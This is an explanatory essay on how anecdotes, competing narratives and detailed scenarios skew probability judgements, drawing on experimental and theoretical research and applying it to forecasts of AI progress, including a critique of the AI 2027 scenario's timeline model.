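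To estimate how much resetting slows learning, Albertazzi and colleagues simulated people who reset as often as the participants had. With irrelevant details, half of the simulated people needed at least 74 clues to become 95% sure of one suspect. With "no information" messages, half needed at least 42, close to the 40 for someone who follows Bayes' rule exactly. The simulation extrapolates from ten rounds of behaviour to many more, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

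In this experiment the story made people forget how much they already knew, rather than pushing them towards its own conclusion. Similarly, a reader who has concluded from several studies that AI is reducing junior hiring might finish a long article about one office, full of accurate but irrelevant details, thinking that nobody can tell whether it is. This kind of displacement benefits anyone who wants to delay a decision, and fact-checkers who look only for false statements would miss it.

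Telling the problem as a story did not in itself increase errors. Participants who received the theft story with "no information" messages made smaller errors than those given the version with coloured balls. The irrelevant details increased the errors, which suggests that editing them out may help more than replacing a narrative with a table. Albertazzi and colleagues did not establish why people return to exactly 50%. An extra clue may make people doubt that they understand the situation, and 50% may feel like the safe answer.

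### What people remember the next day

In these experiments, participants answered within minutes, often with the relevant information still on the screen. The comparison between stories and statistics changes when people have to rely on memory. *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann, 2024) found that the effect of a statistic on beliefs faded by 73% within a day, while the effect of a story faded by only 32%.

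In the main experiment, which Graeber and colleagues first described in a 2022 working paper, 985 people estimated the chance that a randomly chosen review of an invented product was positive, starting from 50%. A statistic gave the number of positive reviews among several, such as 4 of 13. A story gave a single review and described the customer's experience, such as stale fish and a rude waiter at a sushi restaurant.

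Statistics initially moved people's beliefs by 20.6 points and stories by 18.3, close to the 22.0 and 18.7 that Bayes' rule implies when a story counts as a single review. This is evidence against the idea that stories always move people too far, and it contrasts with the experiment on companies, where a story added 9 extra points. A day later, the effect of statistics had fallen to 5.6 points and that of stories to 12.3.

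By then both groups had forgotten some useful information, and reading a story had left people closer to the right answer. The danger arises when someone reads a story and a statistic that point in opposite directions. No participant received both about the same product, but if the two effects simply add up, a person who reads a discouraging statistic and an encouraging story would lean about 2 points against the product on the first day and almost 7 points in its favour by the next, without having learned anything new.

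Graeber and colleagues traced the gap to what people could remember. The next day, 61% correctly recalled that they had read a story and whether it was positive or negative, compared with 27% for statistics. Among people who remembered correctly, beliefs had faded by almost the same amount for stories and statistics. Statistics seem easy to confuse with one another because one set of review counts looks much like the next. The gap also widened when participants had to keep track of more products. When the researchers asked people to imagine a typical review as they read a statistic, its effect lasted longer, even though the imagined details were made up.

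People also remembered neutral stories better than statistics, with 49% recalling them correctly. A story may therefore need to contain praise or blame to keep affecting beliefs after a correction, but distinctive details may be enough to make it more memorable than a statistic. People forgot statistics fastest when the numbers resembled one another, as many of the percentages in the public discussion of AI and jobs do. A laid-off product manager who now drives for Uber is much easier to remember than the difference between a 13-point and a 15-point employment gap.

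### When numbers persuade more

Studies of persuasion often find that numbers are more powerful than stories. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence* (Zebregs, van den Putte and colleagues, 2015) combined earlier experiments in a meta-analysis to see what works in health campaigns. Statistics had a stronger influence on beliefs and attitudes, while narratives had a stronger influence on what people intended to do.

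A larger meta-analysis of 61 papers, *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts* (Freling, Yang and colleagues, 2020), found that anecdotes were more persuasive when people were emotionally engaged, for example because a threat was severe, concerned health or affected them personally. Statistics were more persuasive when the threat was mild, did not concern health or affected other people.

This evidence contradicts the popular claim that stories persuade more than facts. It is less informative about whether stories displace evidence, because a story can persuade less than a statistic and still persuade too much. If a survey of 1,000 companies moves a reader's belief by 20 points and an anecdote about one company moves it by 10, the survey has the larger effect, but the anecdote may have justified a shift of only 1 point. Persuasion studies rarely have a benchmark for how much beliefs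 should change, which they would need to detect this.

The results of Freling and colleagues suggest who is most at risk of being swayed by stories over statistics. An office worker who fears for her own job is emotionally engaged in the question of whether AI will replace white-collar workers. An economist forecasting growth in 2030 probably isn't, so we would expect statistics to persuade him more.

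Stories may also change decisions without much changing the probabilities people state. *The narrative bias revisited* (Betsch, Haase and colleagues, 2015) found that accounts of single cases can bias judgements of risk even when people also receive a base rate, meaning how often the event happens in general. The bias was strongest when people rated the risk on a non-numerical scale, and those ratings also best predicted what they intended to do. Someone could therefore read about a ruined career and decide to retrain while giving the same probability of losing her job as before, and forecasting questions would not detect the change.

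### How far the results apply to experts and AI

The measured effects are small. If the correct probability is 50% and a story leaves someone at 54.2%, that person's expected Brier score worsens by only 0.042², or about 0.002. Economists' probabilities for slow AI progress differ by tens of points, so a remaining effect of 3 points could not explain much of their disagreement.

The effects would plausibly be larger outside the laboratory, because the stories about companies were short and generic, and participants knew that the firms were invented. Each firm also had only one story. If every new story shifts the starting point again, repeated stories in the same direction could add up, although these experiments did not test this. Nobody can yet tell readers of a scenario for 2028 that it described the wrong world, so the 9 extra points before any correction may be a better guide than the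 3 points that remained afterwards. But the 9 points are weaker evidence of a mistake, because only the corrected case has a benchmark of exactly zero.

Other features of the experiments could exaggerate the effects. Participants knew nothing about the invented firms except what the researchers told them, so they had no prior knowledge to weigh against a story. An economist who has followed payroll data for twenty years has far more to weigh against one anecdote about a graduate, though her knowledge helps less on questions such as growth in 2050, for which little relevant data exist. The experimental stories also differed from public accounts of AI, which usually compete with rival causal explanations of the same facts and invite people to imagine a detailed future.

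Evidence about experts is mostly indirect. Education and numerical skill seem to offer limited protection. Musolff and colleagues found a residue of 2.4 points among people with a university degree and 3.7 among those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants who were good at quantitative tasks also underused retractions in the experiments with coloured balls. But graduates recruited online are not experts on labour markets, and none of these participants had a professional reputation at stake.

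Experts do use stories to persuade other people. Musolff and colleagues cite work by Thaler, Toma and Wang, who found that experts were substantially more likely to use words instead of numbers when they wanted to persuade than when they wanted to inform. Audiences may therefore hear more stories from experts in a heated debate, but this finding doesn't show whether stories also sway the experts themselves.

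A direct test would give economists, investors and professional forecasters identical information about AI adoption at a set of companies. Half would read a table, and half would read an account of one worker followed by the same figures. Each person would then give probabilities for outcomes due within a year, and do so again a month later without seeing the material. If the two groups gave nearly the same answers both times, the laboratory findings would be weak evidence about expert opinion on AI. If they agreed at first and diverged after a month, the cause would be memory, and experts could largely avoid the problem by rereading the data before forecasting.

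## How rival explanations compete to fit the same facts

Outside the laboratory, nobody sets the probabilities in advance, so each side in an argument about AI can explain the same figure with its own narrative. Each narrative works like a statistical model because it implies how probable the figure was and therefore what to expect next.

*Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2021) presents a theory of persuasion in which persuaders can't hide or alter the data and can only propose ways of interpreting them. The audience adopts whichever interpretation makes the known data most probable, given its prior beliefs about the world.

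### Explaining six projects

Suppose a company's first four AI projects fail and the next two succeed. One explanation is luck, with each project having a one-in-three chance of success. The probability of this exact sequence is then (2/3)⁴ × (1/3)², or about 0.022. A consultant instead credits the new head of AI appointed after the fourth project, claiming that failure was certain until then and success has been certain since. The sequence has a probability of 1 under this explanation, which therefore fits about 46 times better than luck.

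The consultant's explanation fits so well because he chose the date of the change and the two success rates after he knew the results. Luck can't fit them as closely, since even the most probable sequence at a one-in-three success rate, six failures, has a probability of only 9%.

Schwartzstein and Sunderam's rule removes part of his advantage because the audience averages over all the success rates it thought possible beforehand. The table shows the effect if the audience thought every rate from 0% to 100% was equally likely. In the last row, the change is also equally likely to have come after any of the first five projects.

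| What the comparison allows for | Probability if the rate was constant | Probability if the rate changed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: rates and date chosen to fit | 0.022 | 1 | 46 |
| Unknown success rates | 0.0095 | 0.067 | 7 |
| Unknown success rates and unknown date | 0.0095 | 0.025 | 2.6 |

Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that people overlook a persuader's freedom to choose an explanation after seeing the facts, and that they fully accept the one that fits best. Such people would consider only the ratio of 7 and give the seventh project a 75% chance of success, compared with 37.5% if the rate had been constant. The ratio of 2.6 justifies less confidence. Someone who began with even odds on whether the rate had changed should now think there is a 72% chance that it changed, and should remain unsure when it happened.

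In the paper's example, an entrepreneur has two failed start-ups followed by three successes, though the true chance of success never changed. An investor who knows this puts the chance that the next start-up succeeds at 57%. A persuader who claims that only the last three count can raise the estimate to 80%, because the record is more likely under that account (8.3%) than under the true one (1.7%).

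### Why a persuader can't claim anything he likes

An explanation that makes the data nearly certain can't change beliefs much, because people learn little from data they should have expected. Suppose an investor thinks 20% of funds are good, and his own explanation gave a fund a 35% chance of the high returns it earned last year. If a broker claims that only good funds earn high returns, the returns had at most a 20% chance under that explanation, so the investor keeps his own. To persuade him, the broker has to concede that some bad funds also do well, and can then raise the investor's belief that the fund is good to at most 0.20/0.35, or 57%.

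People are easiest to persuade when the data are unlikely under the explanation they already hold. A long record of noisy results is always unlikely, because any exact sequence is improbable. Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove that more data help a persuader if the audience is open to many interpretations, but limit the persuader if everyone interprets the data the same way. If the theory is right, several more years of noisy growth and employment figures could widen the range of narratives about AI that people will accept.

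### When persuaders compete

In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory, rival persuaders often fail to expose each other's errors. They prove that when one persuader wants the audience's estimate to be as high as possible, another wants it as low as possible, and the audience will consider any interpretation, the only stable outcome is for the audience to keep its prior, as though it had seen no data. Any explanation that raises the estimate fits the data imperfectly, so the pessimist can beat it with one that fits better, and the optimist can do the same to any explanation that lowers the estimate. The contest ends when someone claims that the results were inevitable whatever the truth, because that explanation fits perfectly and gives the audience no reason to change its estimate.

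Honest persuaders can face a choice between describing the true process and limiting a rival's influence. In the entrepreneur example, an investor open to any interpretation would reach an estimate of 99% if the persuader's only opponent described the true process. The opponent could hold the estimate to 76% by instead offering a false explanation that leads to the correct forecast and fits the record 29 times better than the true one.

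The theory predicts that people overreact to data when they hear one persuader and underreact when they hear several with opposite aims. Someone who hears that a hiring figure proves AI is taking jobs, and then that the figure only reflects interest rates, may return to her original belief even if the figure was informative. Competition eliminates the effect of the data only if the audience will accept any interpretation. People usually rule some out, so competition weakens the effect without removing it.

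### Testing the theory

In an experiment in *Narrative Persuasion* (Barron and Fries, 2024), an investor and an adviser both saw whether an invented company had succeeded or failed in each of ten years. They knew that the company had changed its chief executive once and that its chance of success had been constant under each executive. Investors earned more for accurately estimating the chance of success under the new executive. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was high, some if it was low and some if it was accurate, and investors didn't know which kind of adviser they had.

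Each adviser sent a year for the change and success rates for before and after it. Only the later rate affected anyone's pay, but advisers adjusted the year and the earlier rate to make it credible. For example, an adviser who wanted a high estimate of the later rate could move the change from year 6 to year 3, so that more good years fell under the new executive, and lower the earlier rate to match.

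Investors' estimates moved in the direction that suited their advisers, even when both knew the adviser had no extra information. People believed a narrative less when the researchers made it fit the facts worse. Advisers exaggerated less when they faced a rival whose narrative fit better. But when investors had to choose between the true process and an adviser's narrative, they chose the narrative 49% of the time, and none of three measures designed to protect them brought the average investor closer to the truth.

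The 49% is less alarming than it sounds. Ten results reveal little about when a hidden change took place, so even a careful investor would often choose wrongly. Advisers who knew nothing extra still influenced participants, which is stronger evidence for the theory because a careful investor could have ignored them. But as in the experiments on stories, participants had no outside knowledge to weigh against what they heard.

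### Causal diagrams and hopeful narratives

Eliaz and Spiegler (2020), in *A Model of Competing Narratives*, represent a narrative as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and no loops. Two people can use the same variables, draw the arrows differently and reach opposite conclusions. In one of their examples, a government chooses between a tough and a conciliatory policy towards a hostile regime, and the narratives add a third variable, nationalism in the rival country.

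Suppose there were 50 episodes of each policy and the regime fell in 25 of each, so the policy made no difference. Suppose also that nationalism was strong only in the 25 episodes where the policy was tough and the regime survived.

- **Policy → nationalism → regime.** Here the policy works by changing nationalism. The regime fell in 50 of the 75 episodes with weak nationalism and in none of the others. Nationalism was always weak under conciliation but only half the time under toughness. Combining these facts gives the regime a 67% chance of falling under conciliation and 33% under toughness.
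- **Policy → regime ← nationalism.** Here nationalism is a background condition, weak 75% of the time. Whenever a tough policy coincided with weak nationalism, the regime fell. Toughness therefore seems to give a 75% chance, and the same reasoning gives conciliation 37.5%.

Both arguments use accurate figures but combine them incorrectly. Comparing policies with outcomes directly would give 50% in both cases.

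Eliaz and Spiegler assume that people choose a combination of narrative and policy by weighing the hope it gives them against the discomfort of departing from the policy they would otherwise prefer. One citizen has almost no influence on public policy, so a pleasant false belief does her little harm. In their model, a narrative misleads people less as the policy it supports becomes more common, so a rival narrative can gain support. The public therefore ends up divided between two policies, or swings between them. *Competing Narratives and Belief Cycles* (2023) reports similar swings in whether people believed that precautions against infection worked, as their sense of the risk changed and they met conflicting information.

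The preference for hope is an assumption of the model, and it seems less plausible for investors, who lose money when they are too optimistic. It also doesn't explain why frightening accounts of AI attract so much attention, unless those accounts come with a policy meant to avert the danger.

### Explaining inflation

US inflation rose from 6.2% to 9.1% between late 2021 and mid-2022, and commentators disagreed about the cause. In *Narratives about the Macroeconomy*, Andre, Haaland and colleagues (2026) asked more than 10,000 members of US households and 111 academic economists to explain the rise in their own words. Trained coders turned the answers into causal diagrams. The table gives the share of each group that mentioned each cause in November 2021.

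| Cause | Households | Economists |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain problems | 30% | 58% |
| Government spending | 17% | 50% |
| Loose monetary policy | 5% | 38% |
| Government mismanagement | 32% | 1% |
| Price gouging | 8% | 0% |

Economists named more causes but disagreed among themselves too, and no cause appeared in more than 58% of their answers. Households' narratives also changed with events. The share who mentioned energy rose from 12% in January 2022 to 28% in March, after Russia invaded Ukraine.

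To test whether narratives affect how people read new data, researchers gave 997 people one of two explanations for past inflation, government spending or the energy crisis. They then showed each person one of two professional forecasts for government spending, a 4% fall or a 6% rise. The higher forecast raised expected inflation by 1.8 percentage points among people who had read about spending. Among those who had read about energy, the increase was 0.3 points, which could easily be chance.

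A spending forecast is relevant to inflation if spending drives inflation, and much less relevant if energy does. Two people who believe different narratives about inflation can therefore both follow Bayes' rule and disagree about whether a figure is evidence at all, because they take the probabilities in the likelihood ratio from their narratives.

If people made a mistake, it was in adopting the narrative too readily. In another of the experiments, a short account of pent-up demand after the pandemic raised the share of participants who mentioned that cause a day later from 3% to 41%, and it lowered expected inflation by 0.7 points. But participants knew that experts had offered this explanation, which is information too, so we can't tell how much of the change came from the narrative displacing evidence.

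### The loveliest explanation and the likeliest

In *Inference to the Best Explanation* (1991), the philosopher Peter Lipton distinguished two senses of the "best" explanation: the likeliest, which is the most probable, and the loveliest, which would give us the most understanding if it were true. The explanation that opium makes people sleepy because it has a "dormitive power" is very likely true but explains almost nothing. Some conspiracy theories are lovely because they connect many facts through one plan, but they are very unlikely.

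Lipton argued that people judge how likely an explanation is to be true by how satisfying it is, and that this is often a good guide. Critics ask why satisfying explanations should tend to be true. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen also objected that the best explanation anyone has thought of may still be a bad one.

In the example of the six projects, the new head of AI is a more satisfying explanation than luck, but how likely it is depends partly on how often such changes happen. If one company in ten undergoes a lasting change of this kind, the starting odds are 1 to 9, and a likelihood ratio of 2.6 raises the probability from 10% to only 22%. The audience in Schwartzstein and Sunderam's model ignores the starting odds because it judges explanations only by how well they fit the facts.

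Philosophers also dispute whether a fact supports a theory more strongly if the theory predicted it than if someone built the theory to fit it. In the nineteenth century, William Whewell thought that successful predictions had special force, and John Stuart Mill denied it. Mill's supporters can point out that the probability of the data given the theory does not depend on when someone thought of the theory. Lipton replied that a theorist who already knows the data has a motive to force the theory to fit, in ways that other people may not notice. *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober, 2004) gives a statistical version of this reply, in which a theory tailored to known data may fit noise as if it were a pattern.

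Both sides have a point about the six projects. The ratio fell from 46 to 2.6 because we counted the success rates and dates the consultant could have chosen, and that correction didn't depend on when he spoke. But nobody can list all the explanations that someone telling a public narrative about AI could have offered instead, so a prediction made in advance is a practical substitute, provided it rules out some results. Aina's *Tailored Stories* studies persuaders who supply interpretations before the data arrive, so that they can have one ready for each possible result. If an optimist can always blame flat productivity on a lag, for example, no productivity figures could count against the forecast.

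### Two readings of one AI series

OpenAI's estimate of its agents' success rate on two- to four-hour research tasks rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. The rise could reflect a steady trend towards automated research, which *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes step by step. It could also reflect the slow spread of an ordinary technology, with agents mastering short, easily checked tasks first, improving more slowly on the rest, and saving little time until laboratories reorganise their work around them.

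Two data points fit both readings and are too few to determine the trend. By May 2027, the success rate would reach 69% on a straight line, 92% if it doubled again, and 71% on an S-shaped curve, where the odds of success keep growing at the same pace. Even then, believers in the trend could blame a stall on a shortage of computing power, and believers in slow diffusion could say that a leap occurred only because the tasks were easy to check.

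They could avoid this by stating probabilities now. The probabilities in the table are only illustrative, and people who hold each view should supply their own.

| Observation by the end of 2027 | Probability on a steady trend | Probability on slow diffusion | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on two- to four-hour tasks passes 70% | 90% | 60% | 1.5 |
| AI assists more than 10% of US work hours | 40% | 35% | 1.1 |
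| Success on tasks that take a person a week passes 50% | 60% | 10% | 6 |
| In a randomised trial, agents halve the staff time that whole research projects take | 50% | 10% | 5 |

A further rise in OpenAI's existing measure would do little to show which side is right, because both expect agents to get better at short tasks. Figures on AI use across the economy would help even less, since a few laboratories could automate much of their research while most firms changed slowly. Week-long tasks and whole projects are a better test because they include the planning and checking that, on the slow-diffusion reading, hold agents back.

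The two informative observations overlap, because agents that could finish week-long tasks would probably speed up whole projects too. Seeing both would therefore justify a ratio well below 30 (6 × 5). Missing a milestone is also weaker evidence than reaching it. With these probabilities, someone who began with even odds should give the trend an 86% chance if agents pass 50% on week-long tasks by the end of 2027, and a 31% chance if they don't.

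## Detailed scenarios: what they distort and what they are good for

Once readers accept one interpretation of a trend in AI, detailed scenarios help them imagine where it leads by describing a sequence of events. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes rival companies, a race between the US and China, and the stages by which AI takes over AI research. Such detail can make a future feel more likely, although each added event makes the full sequence less likely.

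### How probabilities multiply

Suppose a scenario requires five events, each with an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all five is 0.8⁵, or 33%, and a sixth event at 80% would reduce it to 26%. A reader who finds every step convincing may think the whole scenario is about as likely as a typical step.

Multiplying the five 80% estimates works only if each is the chance of that step given that the earlier ones have happened. If someone judged each step in isolation, the chance of all five could be as high as 80%, because one breakthrough might cause them all.

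Sceptics who overlook this can make a future look too unlikely. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, and noted that a 50% chance at each would give him about a 2% chance overall. Trump won the nomination. One result can't prove a 2% forecast wrong, but 50% was probably too low for the later stages, because a candidate who has survived four stages is stronger than he looked at the start.

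An outcome can also be much more likely than any one scenario that leads to it. If the five-step path has a 33% chance and other paths to the same outcome add 30%, the outcome has a 63% chance. Refuting one step of *AI 2027* therefore rules out one route to automated AI research, but not the others.

### Forecasters who rated the longer story higher

The chance that two things both happen can't exceed the chance of either one. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, called violating this rule the **conjunction fallacy**. They tested for it with 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, most of them professional analysts, and with 245 students. Each person estimated the chance of an event in 1983, either alone or together with a possible cause.

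| Who estimated | Event by itself | Event with a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | US and Soviet Union break off diplomatic relations: 0.14% | The same, and the Soviet Union invades Poland: 0.47% |
| Forecasters | US oil consumption falls 30%: 0.22% | The same, and oil prices rise dramatically: 0.36% |
| Students | A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people: 2.2% | An earthquake in California causes such a flood: 3.1% |

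Forecasters thought a diplomatic break more than three times as likely when the question supplied a cause for it. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people judge how strongly the cause would lead to the effect, and that this raises their estimate of the two happening together. In another test, 58% of students thought a randomly chosen man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the age and the heart attack belonged to different men, so that one could not explain the other, only 29% made the equivalent error.

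These results don't show how common the error is, because Tversky and Kahneman designed the questions to provoke it. The forecasters' estimates for both versions were also so low that either would have earned a nearly perfect Brier score. A threefold error matters more when a decision depends on whether a disaster has a 1% or a 3% chance.

Critics have also argued that respondents were answering a different, sensible question, such as which description is more informative. Tversky and Kahneman agreed that a specific statement can be more useful than a vague one. A forecast of 6% to 9% inflation, for example, is more valuable than one of 3% to 12%, though less likely to be right. But they found the same error when students bet real money on sequences of die rolls, in a task that did not use the word "probable".

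Wording still made a large difference. When the heart attack question asked for percentages, 65% of students gave the higher figure to the combined description. The rate was 25% when students estimated how many of 100 men fitted each description, and 11% when they also estimated beforehand how many of the men were over 55. A reader of a scenario can use the same approach by imagining 100 possible futures, estimating in how many the outcome occurs, and only then estimating in how many of those it occurs by the route described.

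### What imagining a future does to experts

Imagining an outcome can make it seem more likely. Before the US presidential election of 1976, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Each group then rated the victory it had imagined as more likely than the other group did. Steven Sherman and colleagues later asked students to imagine catching an invented disease. Students thought they were more likely to catch it if its symptoms were easy to picture, such as headaches, and less likely if the symptoms were hard to picture. If the same is true of technology, people will tend to overestimate the chance of a sudden collapse or breakthrough relative to that of a slow, uneven spread of AI through thousands of firms, which is much harder to picture.

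Consultants often recommend scenarios as a cure for overconfidence. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock tested this by having political experts imagine different futures for Canada, including its possible breakup, and for the Japanese economy.

According to the economist Bryan Caplan's summary for Econlib (2006), the experts' probabilities for all the possible futures of Canada added up to about 100% before the exercise. Afterwards, the average expert's added up to 158%. Dividing each estimate by 1.58 would make such a set consistent, which turns a 30% chance into 19%. The experts had also raised their probabilities for events that did not happen, so their accuracy fell.

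The exercise did the most harm to foxes who specialised in the topic. Tetlock attributed this to vivid images and plausible plots, which make it hard to keep all the other possibilities in mind. A fox who was an expert on Canada could think of convincing reasons why Quebec might leave and why Alberta might then follow, while hedgehogs dismissed such possibilities at once. Knowledge and an open mind, which usually help forecasters, made these foxes easier to mislead.

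Canada did not break up, and an exercise that makes people take change more seriously will look bad when little changes. Had Quebec left, the higher probabilities might have seemed wise, but a total of 158% would still have been wrong.

Other evidence suggests that scenarios can improve forecasts if people have to make the probabilities of all the options add up to 100%. In a large forecasting tournament, some participants had less than an hour of training a year in building scenarios. The training covered assumptions, causes, and best and worst cases, and it included the 100% rule. *Better forecasting*, on the Jason Collins blog, reports that it improved accuracy by around 10%, about as much as training in base rates and other statistical methods. The tournament also had different participants and questions from Tetlock's exercise, so the 100% rule may not explain all of the difference in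 results.

### The case for deciding with stories

Some defenders of stories think that judging them as probability estimates misses their purpose. In *Conviction Narrative Theory* (2023), Samuel Johnson, Avri Bilovich and David Tuckett consider choices under **radical uncertainty**, where people can't list all the possible outcomes or assign them probabilities. They propose that people then adopt a narrative that seems to explain the situation, use it to imagine the result of each option, and choose the option whose imagined future feels best. They also stress that people get many of their narratives from others. Tuckett had previously interviewed fund managers, who needed enough conviction to hold an investment despite doubts they could not resolve.

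A student choosing between a computing degree and a nursing degree also can't list every way AI might change either job by 2040, but she has to choose, and a narrative lets her act. Critics of this view question how sharply narratives differ from probabilities, since a person can use both. They can also point out that choices imply probabilities. If she gives up $10,000 a year in expected pay to avoid an occupation she thinks AI might destroy, she is treating the danger as large enough to justify the loss, whether or not she states a probability.

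The economists John Kay and Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, give advice based on a similar idea in *Radical Uncertainty* (2020). They recommend asking "What is going on here?" and building a "reference narrative", a realistic account of how events should unfold. In their view, decision-makers should then invite challenges to it and choose plans that would still work if it proved wrong. One of their examples is President Obama's 2011 decision to raid the compound where Osama bin Laden was thought to be hiding. His advisers gave him very different probabilities that bin Laden was there, and Kay and King argue that these numbers obscured the uncertainty more than they helped him decide.

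The sociologist Jens Beckert explains why economies depend on such accounts. In *Imagined Futures* (2016), he calls the images of the future that people act on **fictional expectations**. They are fictional because nobody can observe the future, not because they are false, and investors and entrepreneurs have to act as if one version of it were true. Shared expectations also coordinate people, since a company will build a chip factory only if it expects others to build data centres. Firms and governments therefore compete to make their own version credible.

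These three accounts plausibly explain why people need stories in order to act, but they don't show that the most convincing story is a good guide. Tversky and Kahneman note that the conjunction rule applies even to systems designed for vaguer beliefs, such as those that give each event an upper and a lower probability. Someone who refuses to put a number on a takeover of AI research by AI still shouldn't think that it is more likely to happen along one specific path than to happen at all.

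A story can itself create conviction, which is a further problem. In Musolff and colleagues' experiments on invented companies, people who had seen an irrelevant story gave worse answers and were more confident in them. Kay and King's advice addresses this problem better than Conviction Narrative Theory, because they want decision-makers to challenge the narrative before acting, while the theory mostly describes how people come to feel sure.

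Specialists in scenario planning make narrower claims. Derbyshire (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, recommends scenarios as "structured acts of imagination" that prepare organisations for events outside their normal risk assessments. *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events* reviews statistical forecasting, expert judgement and prediction markets, and finds that all three have fundamental weaknesses when events are rare. It treats scenario planning as a planning aid rather than a forecasting method, and considers scenario planning problematic too. A Brookings (2020) study of how security analysts use fiction favours considering possibilities as well as probabilities, but warns against relying on a single scenario or an overly evocative one.

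### When waiting for evidence is costly

Governments may have to make decisions about AI before good evidence exists. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this the **evidence dilemma**. Policymakers who act early on limited evidence may adopt measures that prove unnecessary or ineffective, but if they wait for stronger evidence, a dangerous ability may appear too quickly for them to respond.

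A low probability can be enough to justify action. If a safeguard costs $1 billion and would prevent a $50 billion loss, it is worth buying when the chance of the loss is above 2%. A story can therefore change the decision without making anyone think the disaster is likely. Suppose the chance is 1%, and a vivid scenario inflates policymakers' estimate as much as the invasion of Poland inflated the forecasters' estimate. They will act on 3.4% and buy a safeguard that isn't worth its cost. A reassuring story that lowers a justified 5% to 1% would lead them to skip a safeguard worth buying, which in this example is the more expensive mistake.

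In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue that demanding strong evidence before any regulation can be a way to delay it, as it was for the tobacco and fossil fuel industries. They favour rules that produce evidence, such as requirements for companies to document and report their practices. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are much more sceptical of AI catastrophe and have argued that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they nevertheless recommend reducing uncertainty and making society more resilient, because those policies help in many possible futures.

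This agreement covers measures that take little money or effort and would be useful in most futures. It doesn't extend to a long pause in AI development, which could do great harm if the danger is small and might be the only adequate response if it is large and near. Whether to pause depends heavily on how likely each case is, and scenarios are least reliable for judging likelihood.

### The model behind AI 2027

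*AI 2027* is a good test of both positions because its stated goal is predictive accuracy and it makes dated, numerical claims. The scenario is based on trend extrapolation, war games, expert feedback and lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's experience at OpenAI. It has two endings, one in which the AI race continues and one in which it slows.

A defender of *AI 2027*, commenting on the newsletter Interconnects, summarised its core argument. AI companies have a reasonable chance, perhaps above 20%, of building a "superhuman coder" that can fully automate research engineering within a few years. People without AI help might then need about five more years to build AI that can automate all AI research. In *AI 2027*, superhuman coders make progress five times faster, which would cut those five years to one, and later systems speed it up further.

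The title gives the single year the team thought most likely, but many readers took it as a prediction that all this would happen in 2027. The team's medians were later. Kokotajlo's was 2028, and in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, his co-author Scott Alexander suggested reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed. Suppose a forecaster gives a breakthrough a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, with the rest spread thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but there is a 75% chance that the breakthrough comes later. When the critical post *My AI Predictions for 2027* argued for a slower future, someone replying on behalf of the scenario's team said they all agreed that it would take longer than 2027.

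In a 2026 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety, the co-author Eli Lifland said that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that specific hypotheses are valuable even when they are unlikely. That is a sound defence of detailed scenarios, and Tversky and Kahneman would accept it. But readers who see the specific year may miss the distribution around it.

The timing depended on a model of AI's "time horizon", which METR defines as the length of task, measured in human working time, that AI can complete with a given reliability. One of the model's assumptions was that each doubling of this horizon takes 10% less time than the last. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), the pseudonymous blogger titotal objected that such a curve reaches infinity within a few years and depends surprisingly little on how capable AI is today.

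For example, if the first doubling takes 5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, an unlimited number of doublings would take only 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50 months. The table gives the time needed to reach tasks that take a person a month (167 working hours).

| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | If every doubling takes 5 months | If each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
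| 15 minutes | 9.4 | 47 months | 31 months |
| 15 seconds | 15.3 | 76 months | 40 months |

An AI that starts out 60 times less capable on this measure reaches the same point only nine months later if doublings accelerate, but more than two years later if they don't. The forecast date therefore depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve. Current data can't easily confirm that shape, because accelerating and steady trends look similar at first.

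The team has accepted much of this. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they acknowledged that people strongly disagree about how far the trend accelerates, and that nobody knows what time horizon would correspond to fully automated coding. They had also published a graph with an error. The forecasting group FutureSearch, which helped write the original timelines forecast, had expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the others did, according to a copy of its retrospective on Longterm Wiki.

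### Changes of date in both directions

Since publishing the scenario, its authors have moved their forecasts later and then earlier again, but their updates use different milestones. One is an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather give up its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Another is a "superhuman AI researcher", a stronger system that a company would give up all its human researchers to keep.

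| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder, at the start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| Automated coder, April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| Superhuman AI researcher, November 2026 | 2027 | 2027 |

The move to later dates drew news coverage. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead responded in January 2026 with a post correcting misunderstandings, and a summary on Longterm Wiki describes their changes as gradual rather than dramatic. People who treated the later dates as a refutation made the same mistake as those who had taken 2027 for a firm prediction.

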